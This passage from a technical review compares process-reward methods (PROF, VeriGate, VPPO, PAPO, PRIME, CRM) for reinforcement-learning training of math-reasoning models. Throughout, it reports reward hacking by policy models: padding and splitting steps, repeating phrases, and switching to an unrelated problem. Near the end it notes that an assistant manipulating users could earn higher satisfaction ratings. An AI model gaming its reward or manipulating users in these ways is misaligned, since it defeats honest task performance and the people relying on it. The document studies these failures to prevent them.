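The better version of PROF beats outcome-only training by 1.8 to 3.0 points, but which version is better varies by policy model. PROF-POS improved on all five test sets with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and with LLaMA. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, its whole gain came from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and it was slightly behind on the other four sets. PROF-BOTH did worse than outcome-only training on LLaMA. Ye and colleagues suggest that filtering wrong solutions as well as correct ones, as PROF-BOTH does, speeds up learning but makes the method depend more on the scorer.

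Blending did worse than the outcome reward alone in all three cases. In the blended run on the 7-billion-parameter model, entropy, which measures how varied the sampled text is, soon fell almost to zero, while responses kept getting longer. Ye and colleagues conclude that the policy was writing verbose, repetitive steps to raise its mean score. Under PROF, entropy declined gradually and length grew much less.

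*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same ordering on three Qwen3 policies with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Blending ended 1.4 to 3.1 points below outcome-only GRPO. Both teams took their blending weight, 0.8, from an earlier paper by Zou and colleagues. Liu and colleagues' reward is 0.8 times the mean step score, plus 0.2 if the answer is right. A wrong solution with a mean step score of 0.95 therefore earns 0.76, while a right one with a mean of 0.65 earns 0.72. Neither comparison rules out that a much smaller weight on the step score would do better.

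### The cost of oversampling

PROF generates and scores rollouts that it then discards. Ye and colleagues estimate that training on a rollout takes three times as much compute as generating it. If scoring a rollout takes as much compute as generating it, outcome-only GRPO with four rollouts uses 4 + 3·4 = 16 units per problem, while PROF, which generates eight and trains on four, uses 8 + 3·4 + 8 = 28. The main results therefore compare methods that use different amounts of compute.

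To correct for this, the team gave both methods sixteen rollouts on the 7-billion-parameter policy. GRPO trained on all sixteen, using 64 units, and PROF trained on eight, using 56. PROF still did better by almost 2%, with the largest gain on test problems that the untrained model never solved. A filter that kept a random balanced subset did only slightly better than plain GRPO, so most of PROF's gain must come from the step scores rather than from oversampling or balancing.

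Replacing the scorer with a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model lowered PROF's best average only from 51.7 to 51.0. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering tolerates poor scorers better than blending does. But blending did not do worse after the change either, with 47.5 against 47.3.

### VeriGate and problems where every attempt fails

PROF cannot help when all eight rollouts are wrong, which happens often. *VeriGate* reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every attempt at 45.6% of MATH problems before training and 39.9% after one epoch of GRPO.

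*VeriGate* uses ordinary GRPO, without the PRM, when a group contains both right and wrong answers. When every answer is wrong, it sums the PRM's step scores from each step onward, much as *DeepSeekMath* does, but normalizes the sums instead of the individual scores.

Suppose one wrong solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and a second has 0.9 and 0.3. Summing the scores from each step to the end gives 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2 for the first solution and 1.2 and 0.3 for the second. Normalizing all five sums together gives advantages of +1.57, +0.13 and −1.15 for the first and +0.45 and −0.99 for the second, so training encourages the sound opening steps and discourages the bad final ones.

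The paper proves that these advantages stay the same if every sum in the group rises by the same amount or grows by the same factor. A stylistic habit that raises all the scores for a problem equally therefore doesn't change the advantages. The proof doesn't cover padding, which changes only one rollout, so when VeriGate uses step scores, it has the same weakness to padding as other summed rewards. If the second solution adds five trivial steps scoring 0.95, the advantage of its bad step rises from −0.99 to +1.19, and the advantage of the other solution's good opening falls from +1.57 to −0.50.

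The paper's comparisons show that the gate limits the damage. The figures are averages over six test sets for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, computed from the published scores.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| Product of step scores as the only reward | 10.0 |
| The same, but only when every answer is wrong | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without its gate | 21.7 |
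| VeriGate | 27.8 |

With the gate, training worked even with the product of step scores, which had ruined the policy without the gate. How the method distributes credit among steps mattered much less than the gate. The gains over GRPO are smaller than the abstract's "about 20%" and 12% suggest, because those figures average the relative improvements on each test. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, solving three AIME problems instead of two counts as a 50% improvement. Average scores rose by 3.0 points for the smaller policy and 1.6 for the larger one. A variant of GRPO with a different normalization and no PRM reached 26.6 on the smaller policy.

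Another experiment used only 2,969 MATH problems that the policy had failed in every attempt, where the gate is open most of the time. VeriGate did not collapse, and it reached 35.0% on MATH-500, compared with 20.0% for GRPO trained on the same problems. It may have avoided collapse partly because solutions were limited to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for padding.

The paper also scored the solutions with a different PRM, Math-Shepherd's. A policy trained directly on the Qwen scorer scored 0.51 on that scorer but only 0.03 on Math-Shepherd's, while the VeriGate policy scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Directly optimizing the Qwen score evidently led the policy to write solutions that only the Qwen scorer overrates, and VeriGate had less of this effect. Both policies were right less than 2% of the time on these problems, so the VeriGate policy's higher Math-Shepherd score is weak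 evidence of better reasoning.

### Penalizing only what follows the first error

Liu and colleagues also use the PRM only on wrong solutions, but they use its scores only to locate the first error. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the error and everything before it as the good prefix. Every token in a right solution gets a value of 1. In a wrong solution, tokens in the good prefix get 0.5 and tokens from the error onward get 0. VPPO then averages these values over each solution and subtracts the group's mean.

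Suppose a group of four has one right solution and three wrong ones, each sound for the first half of its length. Steps in the wrong solutions score 0.5 before the error and 0 from the error onward, so the solution averages are 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.44. The right solution gets an advantage of +0.56, the sound prefixes get +0.06, and the text from each error onward gets −0.44. If all four are wrong, the prefixes get +0.25 and the rest gets −0.25, so the policy still learns from the group. But if three of the four are right, the sound prefix of the wrong one gets −0.31. For a policy that has already had instruction tuning, Liu and colleagues raise such negative prefix values to zero. With that change, the method penalizes only the text from the error onward.

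Wrong solutions contain usable work. In 3,000 wrong rollouts, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error by the PRM's judgment, and the correct prefix made up 34% of the steps on average. Liu and colleagues also restarted a policy from good prefixes on AIME 2025, and it solved eight problems that it had failed in 32 attempts from scratch. This comparison overstates the benefit because each prefix got 32 continuations and a problem could have many prefixes.

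Finding the first error is a better-defined task than scoring every step, and benchmarks such as ProcessBench measure it directly. On 1,700 wrong solutions from ProcessBench, the scorer found the exact step 63% of the time. It chose too early a step 25% of the time and found no error 4.5% of the time, and both mistakes only withhold reward from good steps. It chose too late a step 7% of the time, which rewards an incorrect step.

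Under VPPO, the policy could still gain reward by splitting its work into shorter steps. The policy marks its own steps by writing "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. Suppose a 100-token step goes wrong in its last 20 tokens. The whole step counts as the error and earns nothing. If the policy splits the same text into five 20-token steps, the first 80 tokens become part of the good prefix. When Liu and colleagues rewarded the full prefix, the number of steps rose steeply. In one published example, the policy took 26 steps to solve a short problem about inverse functions, some as short as "Solve for b".

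Liu and colleagues address this by leaving the end of the prefix unrewarded, over a stretch as long as the problem statement, so small steps just before the error earn nothing. With this change, the step count stayed much lower and the average over eight test sets rose from 34.4 to 35.4. Outcome-only GRPO averaged 33.7, so step splitting had made solutions more verbose without lowering accuracy below that baseline. The incentive to split steps remains wherever the faulty step is longer than the unrewarded stretch, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method still depends on how the policy formats its steps.

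VPPO beat outcome-only GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points across the three policies. It makes each training step about 10% longer, a smaller increase than PROF's. Liu and colleagues also analyze a simplified setting in which a solution is a sequence of H choices between two options, only one sequence is right, and the detector is never wrong. They prove that outcome-only training then needs a number of samples that grows roughly as 2^H, while rewarding correct prefixes needs a number roughly proportional to H.

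### Rewarding quality only when the answer is right

VeriGate and VPPO apply the PRM only to solutions with wrong final answers. This can speed up learning, but it cannot make a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed steps less likely than a sound one, because the PRM's scores don't affect solutions with right answers.

*ReCode* (2025) does this for programming. Its method, originally called Posterior-GRPO, has a learned model that scores the reasoning a policy writes before its code. The score counts only if the program passes its tests:

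gated reward = 1(tests passed) · R_process,

where the first factor is 1 for a passing program and 0 otherwise. Persuasive reasoning attached to a failing program earns nothing. When every program in a group passes, differences in the reasoning score still produce nonzero advantages, whereas PROF learns nothing from such a group. The gate is only as good as the tests, though. A wrong program that slips through a weak test suite also collects the reasoning reward.

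*HaPRL* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent that searches images, multiplying the outcome reward by a score for how well the agent gathered its evidence. The search agent in Verma's book had learned to collect behavior rewards while its answers got worse, but it stopped once those rewards depended on correctness. Verma adds that the gate works only if some rollouts succeed. If almost every rollout fails, the gate withholds the rewards and the policy learns nothing, so gating cannot replace a method like VeriGate.

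In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that multiplying the outcome reward by the quality reward wastes most of the quality signal. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, reads a reference solution and scores the reasoning of the whole attempt 0, 0.5 or 1. PAPO adds the usual outcome advantage, computed over all rollouts, to a second advantage that compares the quality scores of correct solutions with one another and is zero for wrong ones. The same gating would apply to a step scorer, although this judge is not one.

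Suppose four of eight rollouts are right, and the judge scores three of them 1 and the fourth 0.5. Multiplying the outcome reward by the judge's score and then applying GRPO still gives the fourth a positive advantage, +0.13, because the four wrong rollouts lower the average. Under PAPO, its outcome advantage is +1 and its quality advantage is −1.73, for a total of −0.73, so training makes it less likely even though its answer is right. Step rewards should do this to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps, but a sound solution that the judge mistakenly scores 0.5 gets the same penalty.

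On OlympiadBench, a test of 674 competition problems, outcome-only training of Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090. Training with the rewards multiplied together peaked at 46.7%, and PAPO reached 51.3%. Few results on combined rewards have been repeated as often as PAPO's gain on this test, which ranged from 3.3 to 6.1 points across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, averaged over three seeds.

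Without the gate, the judge's score was as easy to exploit as a PRM's. Accuracy fell to 2.4% while the reward reached its maximum. On one number theory problem, all three sampled solutions began properly, then switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors and solved it. The gate removes the reward for doing this, because the answer to the wrong problem fails the check.

### How much exploitation remains

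A policy can exploit the step scorer even when step scores only filter solutions and don't enter the reward. A correct solution that the scorer overrates is more likely to pass the filter, and training raises the probability of only those solutions that pass. Over many updates, the policy shifts toward the kinds of correct solutions that the scorer rates highly.

This pressure is stronger when PROF keeps a smaller share of the correct solutions. If half the rollouts are correct and PROF keeps two of the correct ones, it chooses them from four when it samples eight rollouts and from eight when it samples sixteen. With normally distributed scores, the kept solutions would average 0.66 standard deviations above the mean in the first case and 1.14 in the second. Ye and colleagues varied the number of rollouts sampled from four to sixteen while keeping four. As the number increased, accuracy rose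 and then fell. They attribute the decline to reward hacking. The decline began later with PROF-POS, which uses the scores only on correct solutions, than with PROF-BOTH.

Another filter in the same study ranked solutions only by their number of steps. The policy's step count rose sharply and then suddenly dropped, and accuracy ended at 47.6%, below the 49.9% of outcome-only training. Filtering by a poor criterion can change how a policy writes and lower its accuracy, even when only right answers are rewarded.

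Still, a bad criterion does much less harm as a filter than as a reward. When Ye and colleagues ranked solutions by the sum of their step scores, which favors padding, accuracy was 50.6%, only 1.1 points lower than with the mean. When Cheng and colleagues used the sum as a reward, it destroyed the policy within 25 training steps. A filter chooses among solutions the policy has already written, and a huge score only gets a solution included in the update.

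In the most direct test of gating, Tan and colleagues replaced the judge's score with signals unrelated to quality and trained for the same 1,090 steps. The table shows accuracy on OlympiadBench.

| Added signal | Applied to | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | – | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| Judge's quality score | right solutions | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| Random score, three levels | right solutions | 42.4 | 37.4 |
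| Length of the solution | right solutions | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| Length of the solution | all solutions | 43.1 | 1.7 |

Rewarding length in all solutions destroyed the policy's ability to solve problems. Restricting the same reward to correct solutions prevented the collapse, but the policy still ended up worse than one trained only on outcome rewards. A gate therefore limits the harm from a bad score, but optimizing that score can still make the policy worse.

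The pressure to exploit the scorer can also grow as training succeeds. When every rollout in a group is correct, the quality score alone determines the update, and dividing by the standard deviation turns tiny differences in score into full-sized advantages. In PAPO's run, the share of groups in which the quality score was active rose from about 30% to 70%. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies a similar situation in an artificial task where a program can determine exactly which of a model's cited reasons are relevant. Outcome rewards stopped providing a signal within a few steps. Policies trained with a process verifier that gave too much credit learned to pad their answers, and in every repeated run their true reward fell below that of policies trained with exact process rewards.

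PAPO's solutions grew to about 4,600 tokens, compared with at most about 1,700 when the rewards were multiplied. Accuracy also rose, so the extra text may be useful reasoning, and Tan and colleagues found more explicit checking in it. They report that the judge agreed with human graders on 94.6% of correct solutions. But those solutions came from the untrained model and were mostly much shorter, so the comparison doesn't show whether the trained policy had learned to exploit the judge.

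None of these experiments went far beyond a thousand updates. VeriGate ran for 900 steps on its smaller policy and 800 on its larger one, and VPPO made five passes through about 8,000 problems. PAPO's 1,090 steps were enough to expose the problem with rewarding longer correct answers. At its best point, training with that reward scored two points higher than outcome-only training, so it would have looked like an improvement if the run had stopped there.

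## Training runs that update or redesign the scorer

Filters and gates limit what a policy can gain from the scorer's mistakes without changing the scorer. Other researchers try to improve the scorer itself. Some think it fails because it stays fixed during training while the policy's writing changes, so it ends up scoring text unlike anything it learned from. Others think it measures the wrong thing from the start.

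### What happens to a fixed reward model

The best-known evidence about fixed scorers concerns reward models for whole responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a policy optimizes an imperfect reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labeled by the gold model. They then trained policies against the proxies with PPO and tracked the gold score.

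The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. The curve that fitted best was

R(d) = d · (α − β·log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the proxy. The formula puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). At 2.7 times that distance, the policy has lost everything it gained.

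Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the team warns that this result may depend on their settings.

Random errors in the proxy do not easily explain the decline. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each point of proxy score would still add half a point of true quality. A fall suggests that the policy has moved toward text that the proxy systematically overrates. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs when a policy learns directly from preference data, without a separate reward model.

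### PRIME's updated scorer

The obvious remedy for exploitation is to keep retraining the scorer on the policy's latest solutions, but labeling the steps in those solutions is expensive. DeepSeek gave the resources needed for retraining as one reason for dropping PRMs. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) avoids step labels with a method called PRIME. It uses an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which found that a model trained only on whether final answers are right can also score parts of a solution.

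PRIME starts with three copies of one language model: the policy, the scorer and a frozen reference model. The reward for token y_t is

r_t = β · log( π_φ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t) ),

where π_φ and π_ref are the probabilities that the scorer and the reference model assign to the token after the preceding text, y_<t, and β sets the scale. With β at 0.1, a token that is twice as probable under the scorer as under the reference earns 0.069, and one that is half as probable loses 0.069. At the start the copies are identical, so every token reward is zero.

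Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem (four in the main runs), and a program checks the answers.
2. The program drops some problems according to how often the policy solved them.
3. The scorer and the reference model supply the token rewards.
4. The program updates the scorer on the same solutions, raising the total of the token rewards when the answer is right and lowering it when the answer is wrong.
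5. Each token's advantage combines the outcome reward with the sum of the token rewards from that token to the end, compared with a baseline.
6. The policy is updated with PPO's loss function.

The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on 230,000 worked examples. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics and two programming tests after 240 training steps. REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, and RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others.

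| Algorithm | Outcome only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |

PRIME helped with all four algorithms, which is stronger evidence that it works than a gain with any one of them. With RLOO, it was still ahead by 3.7% after 800 steps. Each training step took 680 seconds instead of 531, or 28% longer, almost entirely because of the scorer's updates. But PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, so it got there in about half the time.

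To test whether the updates mattered, Cui and colleagues trained a scorer on 500,000 additional solutions from other models, then ran PRIME once with this scorer frozen and once with updates. The frozen scorer began with high accuracy at telling the policy's right solutions from its wrong ones, but became steadily less accurate during training. The updated scorer became more accurate, and its policy did better. A scorer that started as a copy of the policy, without the earlier training, did better still, perhaps because it learned only from the kind of text it had to score. Scorer size made little difference in a separate comparison, where scorers with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave average accuracies of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8.

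This is direct evidence that fixed scorers go stale, but it does not show how quickly other scorers will. *Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues) reports no collapse over 3,300 training steps with a fixed Skywork scorer and an outcome reward. The $38 run used batches of eight and a method that changes relatively few weights, so the policy may not have moved far. The paper's aggregation formula also reduces the reward as the number of steps grows, which discourages padding, but it gives most weight to early, high-scoring steps. In the flawed-correct solution from the earlier tables, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, the invalid third step would get about 1% of the weight, so the formula can keep training stable while doing very little to discourage a flaw.

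### Flaws that do not change the answer

PRIME's scorer learns only from final answers, so it has no direct information about a false step in a solution that ends correctly. The token rewards from any given token to the end add up to the score of the whole solution minus the score of the text before that token. In the REINFORCE version, the subtracted score depends only on earlier text, so it acts as a baseline, which can make the updates less noisy but does not change their average direction. On average, PRIME therefore trains the policy to raise the outcome reward plus the learned score of the whole solution.

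That score is a prediction of whether the answer is right. Cui and colleagues point out that, with ideal training, it equals the outcome reward plus a constant that is the same for every solution to the problem. A sound solution and a flawed one that reaches the right answer then receive the same total reward.

One of their comparisons supports this reading. Using the scorer's running total only as a baseline worked much worse than using its token rewards, and the two formulas differ only by the score of the whole solution. Gao, Xu and colleagues found that adding a learned score for the whole solution gave no improvement over the answer checker alone, but their scorer stayed fixed during training.

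A real, imperfect scorer could penalize a harmless false statement if similar statements usually lead to wrong answers elsewhere. Updating the scorer would tend to remove this penalty, because the program labels every solution with a right answer "right", even if its reasoning is flawed, before the scorer learns from it. Updates that correct the scorer's mistakes about wrong answers can therefore also teach it to accept flawed reasoning that leads to right ones. Cui and colleagues list right answers reached through wrong reasoning among the drawbacks of outcome rewards, but they tested PRIME on final answers, so their results don't show whether it reduces such solutions.

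Adding Monte Carlo step labels might not help, because they also measure the chance of success. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports no further improvement from adding *Math-Shepherd*'s labels to the outcome labels.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, also start from the chance of success, but reward only the change in it. A step's progress is

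A^μ = Q^μ(after the step) − Q^μ(before the step),

where Q^μ is the probability that a second model, the prover μ, will reach the right answer from that point. A trained scorer, which they call a process advantage verifier, predicts this quantity. The policy's update then weights each step by

Q^π + α · A^μ,

where Q^π is the policy's own chance of success after the step and α sets the weight on progress.

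Restating the question doesn't change the prover's chance of success, so it earns no progress reward. A scorer that rewards the chance itself would give the same restatement a high score whenever the prover was already likely to succeed. If the predictions of that chance were exact, padding a solution with such restatements would earn no extra progress reward.

The choice of prover matters. If the prover is the policy itself, the progress term adds nothing new, because the ordinary policy-gradient update already credits steps for raising the policy's own chance of success. A very weak prover fails from nearly every point and a very strong one succeeds from nearly every point, so neither distinguishes good steps from bad ones. One useful family of provers makes K attempts and keeps the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the selection is perfect, the prover succeeds with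 probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Suppose a step raises p from 0.1 to 0.2. With four attempts, the prover's chance of success rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the step's score is 0.25. With 64 attempts, the chance was already 0.999 before the step, so the score is only about 0.001. Setlur and colleagues found that provers weaker than the policy could still improve it.

"Rewarding Progress" reports that, in experiments with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with progress rewards was 5 to 6 times as sample-efficient as training with outcome reward models and produced models that were more than 6% more accurate. The main extra computation is in generating the scorer's training data, because the prover model must finish many partial solutions. Cui and colleagues estimate that methods of this kind need about ten times more rollouts for each step than methods that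 only sample whole solutions.

Setlur and colleagues argue that step rewards are meant to increase final accuracy, and that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. Progress rewards are therefore not designed to make every step valid. In the mask problem, the claim about two days in a day would probably earn close to zero, since it hardly changes the chance of reaching 12. The model would get neither the reward for a productive step nor a penalty for the error.

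### Tying each step to the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, blame the way most PRMs score each step without connecting it to the result. Their method, conditional reward modeling (CRM), estimates h_t, the probability that the solution goes irrecoverably wrong at step t, given that it has not done so already. The estimated probability of a right answer and the reward for a step are then

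S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T) and r_t = log(1 − h_t),

where T is the number of steps. If h is 0.05 at three steps and 0.6 at the other, S is 0.34. The three good steps lose 0.05 each and the bad one loses 0.92. The total, −1.07, is the logarithm of S.

As with Clip, no step can earn a positive reward, so padding cannot increase the total. CRM is also partly protected against empty replies, because it is trained to give a low S to any solution that ends in a wrong answer. That protection depends on the scorer also giving empty replies a low S.

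Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. PQM is a scorer trained to rank the steps within a solution, and PURE is the approximate-minimum method. The table gives average accuracy, computed from the published scores, on three larger tests (MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench) and three competition sets (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23).

| Reward | Answer checker | Larger tests | Competition sets |
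|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | no | 46.8 | 26.9 |
| PQM | no | 46.8 | 26.4 |
| PURE | no | 47.8 | 36.6 |
| CRM | no | 52.4 | 44.7 |
| Outcome only | yes | 50.9 | 36.4 |
| PRIME | yes | 50.5 | 38.6 |
| PURE | yes | 54.6 | 38.9 |
| CRM | yes | 55.2 | 44.1 |

CRM without the checker did slightly better than outcome-only training with it. The competition sets contain only 100 problems in total, so the larger tests are more reliable. On the larger tests, adding CRM to the outcome reward gained 4.2 points, but PURE was only 0.6 points behind. PRIME did no better on them than the outcome reward alone, so its gains may not carry over well to other training setups.

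Policies trained with the standard PRM and PQM began to repeat themselves, and their reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. In one sample, which asked for the sum of the first nine terms of an arithmetic sequence, the policy set up the right formulas but made an error in the last calculation. It then wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms:" over and over before producing fragments such as "Let9". Training with CRM's reward did not cause this repetition, even though CRM had no answer checker in these runs.

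The sign of the rewards could explain part of the contrast. Zhang and colleagues tested this by taking logarithms of the other two scorers' outputs, which made the rewards negative. Those policies still exploited their scorers, but their solutions became very short instead of very long, so negative rewards alone did not prevent exploitation. A version of CRM with the positive reward 1 − h_t also failed. Its solutions shrank too, although summing positive rewards should favor padding. Four of this version's six published test scores are identical to those of the logarithmic PRM, so its results may contain a copying error.

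The scorer in these runs learned from *Math-Shepherd*'s data and, unlike PRIME's, stayed useful without updates. A fixed scorer can evidently stay useful for longer if its reward is better defined. CRM reads each rollout much as an ordinary PRM does, so it should add a similar amount of compute during training, but it needs labels for the first wrong step. Without them, its accuracy in choosing among finished solutions to MATH-500 problems fell from 47.0% with 8 candidates to 38.2% with 128, because more candidates gave the scorer trained only on outcomes more chances to pick a solution it overrated. With all the labels, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6% over the same range.

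CRM has the same weakness as PRIME. It defines a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer, and its training treats every solution with a right answer as free of errors. A solution that reaches the right answer despite a false step therefore trains the scorer to accept the false step.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Generative PRMs, which write out an assessment before scoring, can judge validity directly, so in principle they can reject a false statement even if it doesn't harm the answer. Some are trained specifically for this task, but capable reasoning models can do it without special training.

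*Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares general reasoning models with dedicated PRMs at finding errors in ProcessBench solutions. It describes DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as having learned to reason through reinforcement learning without step-level supervision.

| Model | Type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | reasoning model | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning model | 83.5 |
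| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | dedicated PRM | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | dedicated PRM | 73.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | small model trained to imitate R1 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | general model | 49.3 |

The judges also differ in size and in how much they write before deciding, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of outcome training. At 7 billion parameters, the dedicated PRM was far better. Feng and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B on final answers alone and tested it along the way. It got better at finding errors as its accuracy improved, and on the easier problems most of the improvement in judging came within the first 80 training steps. Outcome rewards can evidently teach a model to recognize bad steps, but a model that recognizes them in someone else's solution may still write them in its own.

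The judges were less reliable on problems they could not solve. Based on the published counts, DeepSeek-R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 69% when it could not. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the figures were 73% and 31%. Judging their own work was even harder. On one Chinese olympiad problem, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its 64 solutions, of which 2 were right. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39, of which 10 were right.

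Feng and colleagues did not use these judges as training rewards. Judging by the acceptance rates, a policy rewarded by its own judgment would probably often be rewarded for wrong solutions on hard problems. An answer checker would also give it few correct solutions to learn from on those problems. A judge that writes out its reasoning can still be exploited, as happened with PAPO's judge when training used its score without a gate.

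Reasoning before scoring does not always produce better scores. Zhang and colleagues used CRM and two judges that reason before scoring, R-PRM and GenPRM, to choose among 16 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. Accuracy was 56.4% with CRM, 55.2% with GenPRM and 51.2% with R-PRM.

These judges also take more compute to run because they generate text for every solution they score. In the RLOO runs that Cui and colleagues timed, generating the rollouts took 282 of the 531 seconds in each outcome-only training step. A judge that was the same size as the policy and wrote as much text would add roughly 282 seconds, making each step about 53% longer. A judge as large as DeepSeek-R1 would add far more.

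## Whether flawed steps in correct solutions become rarer

Most of the experiments so far measured answer accuracy, which cannot show whether a policy's correct solutions have become sounder. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that when a checker is imperfect, the information a training program observes is not enough, in general, to detect the errors the checker accepts, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct responses. They propose adding feedback from audits. If "correct" means a right answer reached soundly, the same reasoning applies to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps.

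### Three ways to find flawed steps

Human annotators can directly judge whether steps are valid, but they are expensive and often disagree. For each model, Uesato and colleagues had annotators check 200 solutions with correct answers. One model's trace error, the share of these solutions with at least one bad step, was 2.1% if two annotators both had to find a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough.

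A method that takes fewer resources is to sample continuations from a step and count how many reach the right answer, as is done to produce Monte Carlo labels. Ye and colleagues applied it to problems solved by both a policy trained with GRPO on final answers and one trained with their filter, PROF. With eight continuations per step, PROF's steps scored higher on all five test sets, by 9.2% to 37.4%. But as with Monte Carlo labels, an invalid step can still have a high success rate. The score also depends on which model writes the continuations. If each policy continues its own solutions, the more accurate policy can score higher even when its steps are no more valid.

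In the third method, a strong language model looks for flaws. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with human annotators on 859 solutions with correct answers. Gemini flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that the annotators considered flawed, but also 93 of the 555 they considered sound. It therefore judged 45% of the solutions flawed, compared with the annotators' 35%. About a quarter of the solutions it flagged were ones the annotators considered sound, although Mang and colleagues write that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations.

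A judge's standard can matter as much as its ability. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, having it compare solutions to MATH-500 problems with reference solutions, and found that answers and reasoning almost never differed in correctness. On problems from the same test, Mang and colleagues' Gemini judge flagged 94 of 316 correct solutions, and their annotators flagged 44. The solutions came from different models, but the judge's instructions also differed. Mang and colleagues told it to look for "imprecise points" and listed six kinds of flaw. Rates from different audits are therefore hard to compare, even when the judge is the same.

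### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues compared final-answer training with imitation of human solutions, using no reward model in either case. Trace error was 19.8% with final-answer training and 11.4% with imitation. They also trained two reward models that score every step. The PRM was trained on human labels for each step. The outcome-supervised reward model was trained by labeling each step according to whether the whole solution ended in the right answer.

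In each round of training, the 70-billion-parameter policy wrote 96 solutions per problem and then learned to imitate selected ones. Final-answer training selected solutions with right answers, while the outcome-supervised scorer selected the solution it rated highest. The PRM chose the best of 96 candidates for each step. The table shows percent error when a scorer also chose among 96 solutions at test time. That scorer was the PRM in the last row and the outcome-supervised scorer in the others.

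| Starting policy | Reinforcement learning on | Trace error (range) | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples | final answers | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| Prompted with examples | outcome-supervised scorer | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | none | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | final answers | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 14.2 |
| Imitating human solutions | outcome-supervised scorer | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
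| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error requires process feedback or a reward model that emulates it. Their main evidence is the fall from 12.4% to 5.5% in the first two rows. But the lower ends of the ranges rise from 2.1% to 2.6%, so the improvement depends on mistakes that only one of the two annotators found.

The last three rows are evidence against a large effect of the training reward. Once the policy had learned from human solutions, training on final answers gave about the same trace error as training on the PRM. In their summary, Uesato and colleagues give 12.4% as the best trace error of any model trained directly on final answers, overlooking the 3.7% in their own results. Good worked examples and selection at test time seem to have mattered more than the reward.

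More surprisingly, the outcome-supervised scorer's judgments agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with its own training labels only 77% of the time, probably because recognizing a correct step is easier for the scorer than working out the final answer. Using it to choose among solutions cut the imitating model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error is measured only on solutions with right answers, so the scorer must have been judging more than the answer.

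This result is relevant to PRIME, the method of Cui and colleagues, whose scorer also learns only from final answers. It suggests that a real scorer trained this way can penalize some flaws that don't change the answer. Retraining the scorer does not necessarily remove the penalty at once, since Uesato and colleagues retrained theirs after every round in the run that reached 5.5%. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics. In other domains, misconduct can improve the outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may receive better satisfaction ratings, and a scorer trained on those ratings would not learn to penalize the manipulation.

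### Before and after PROF

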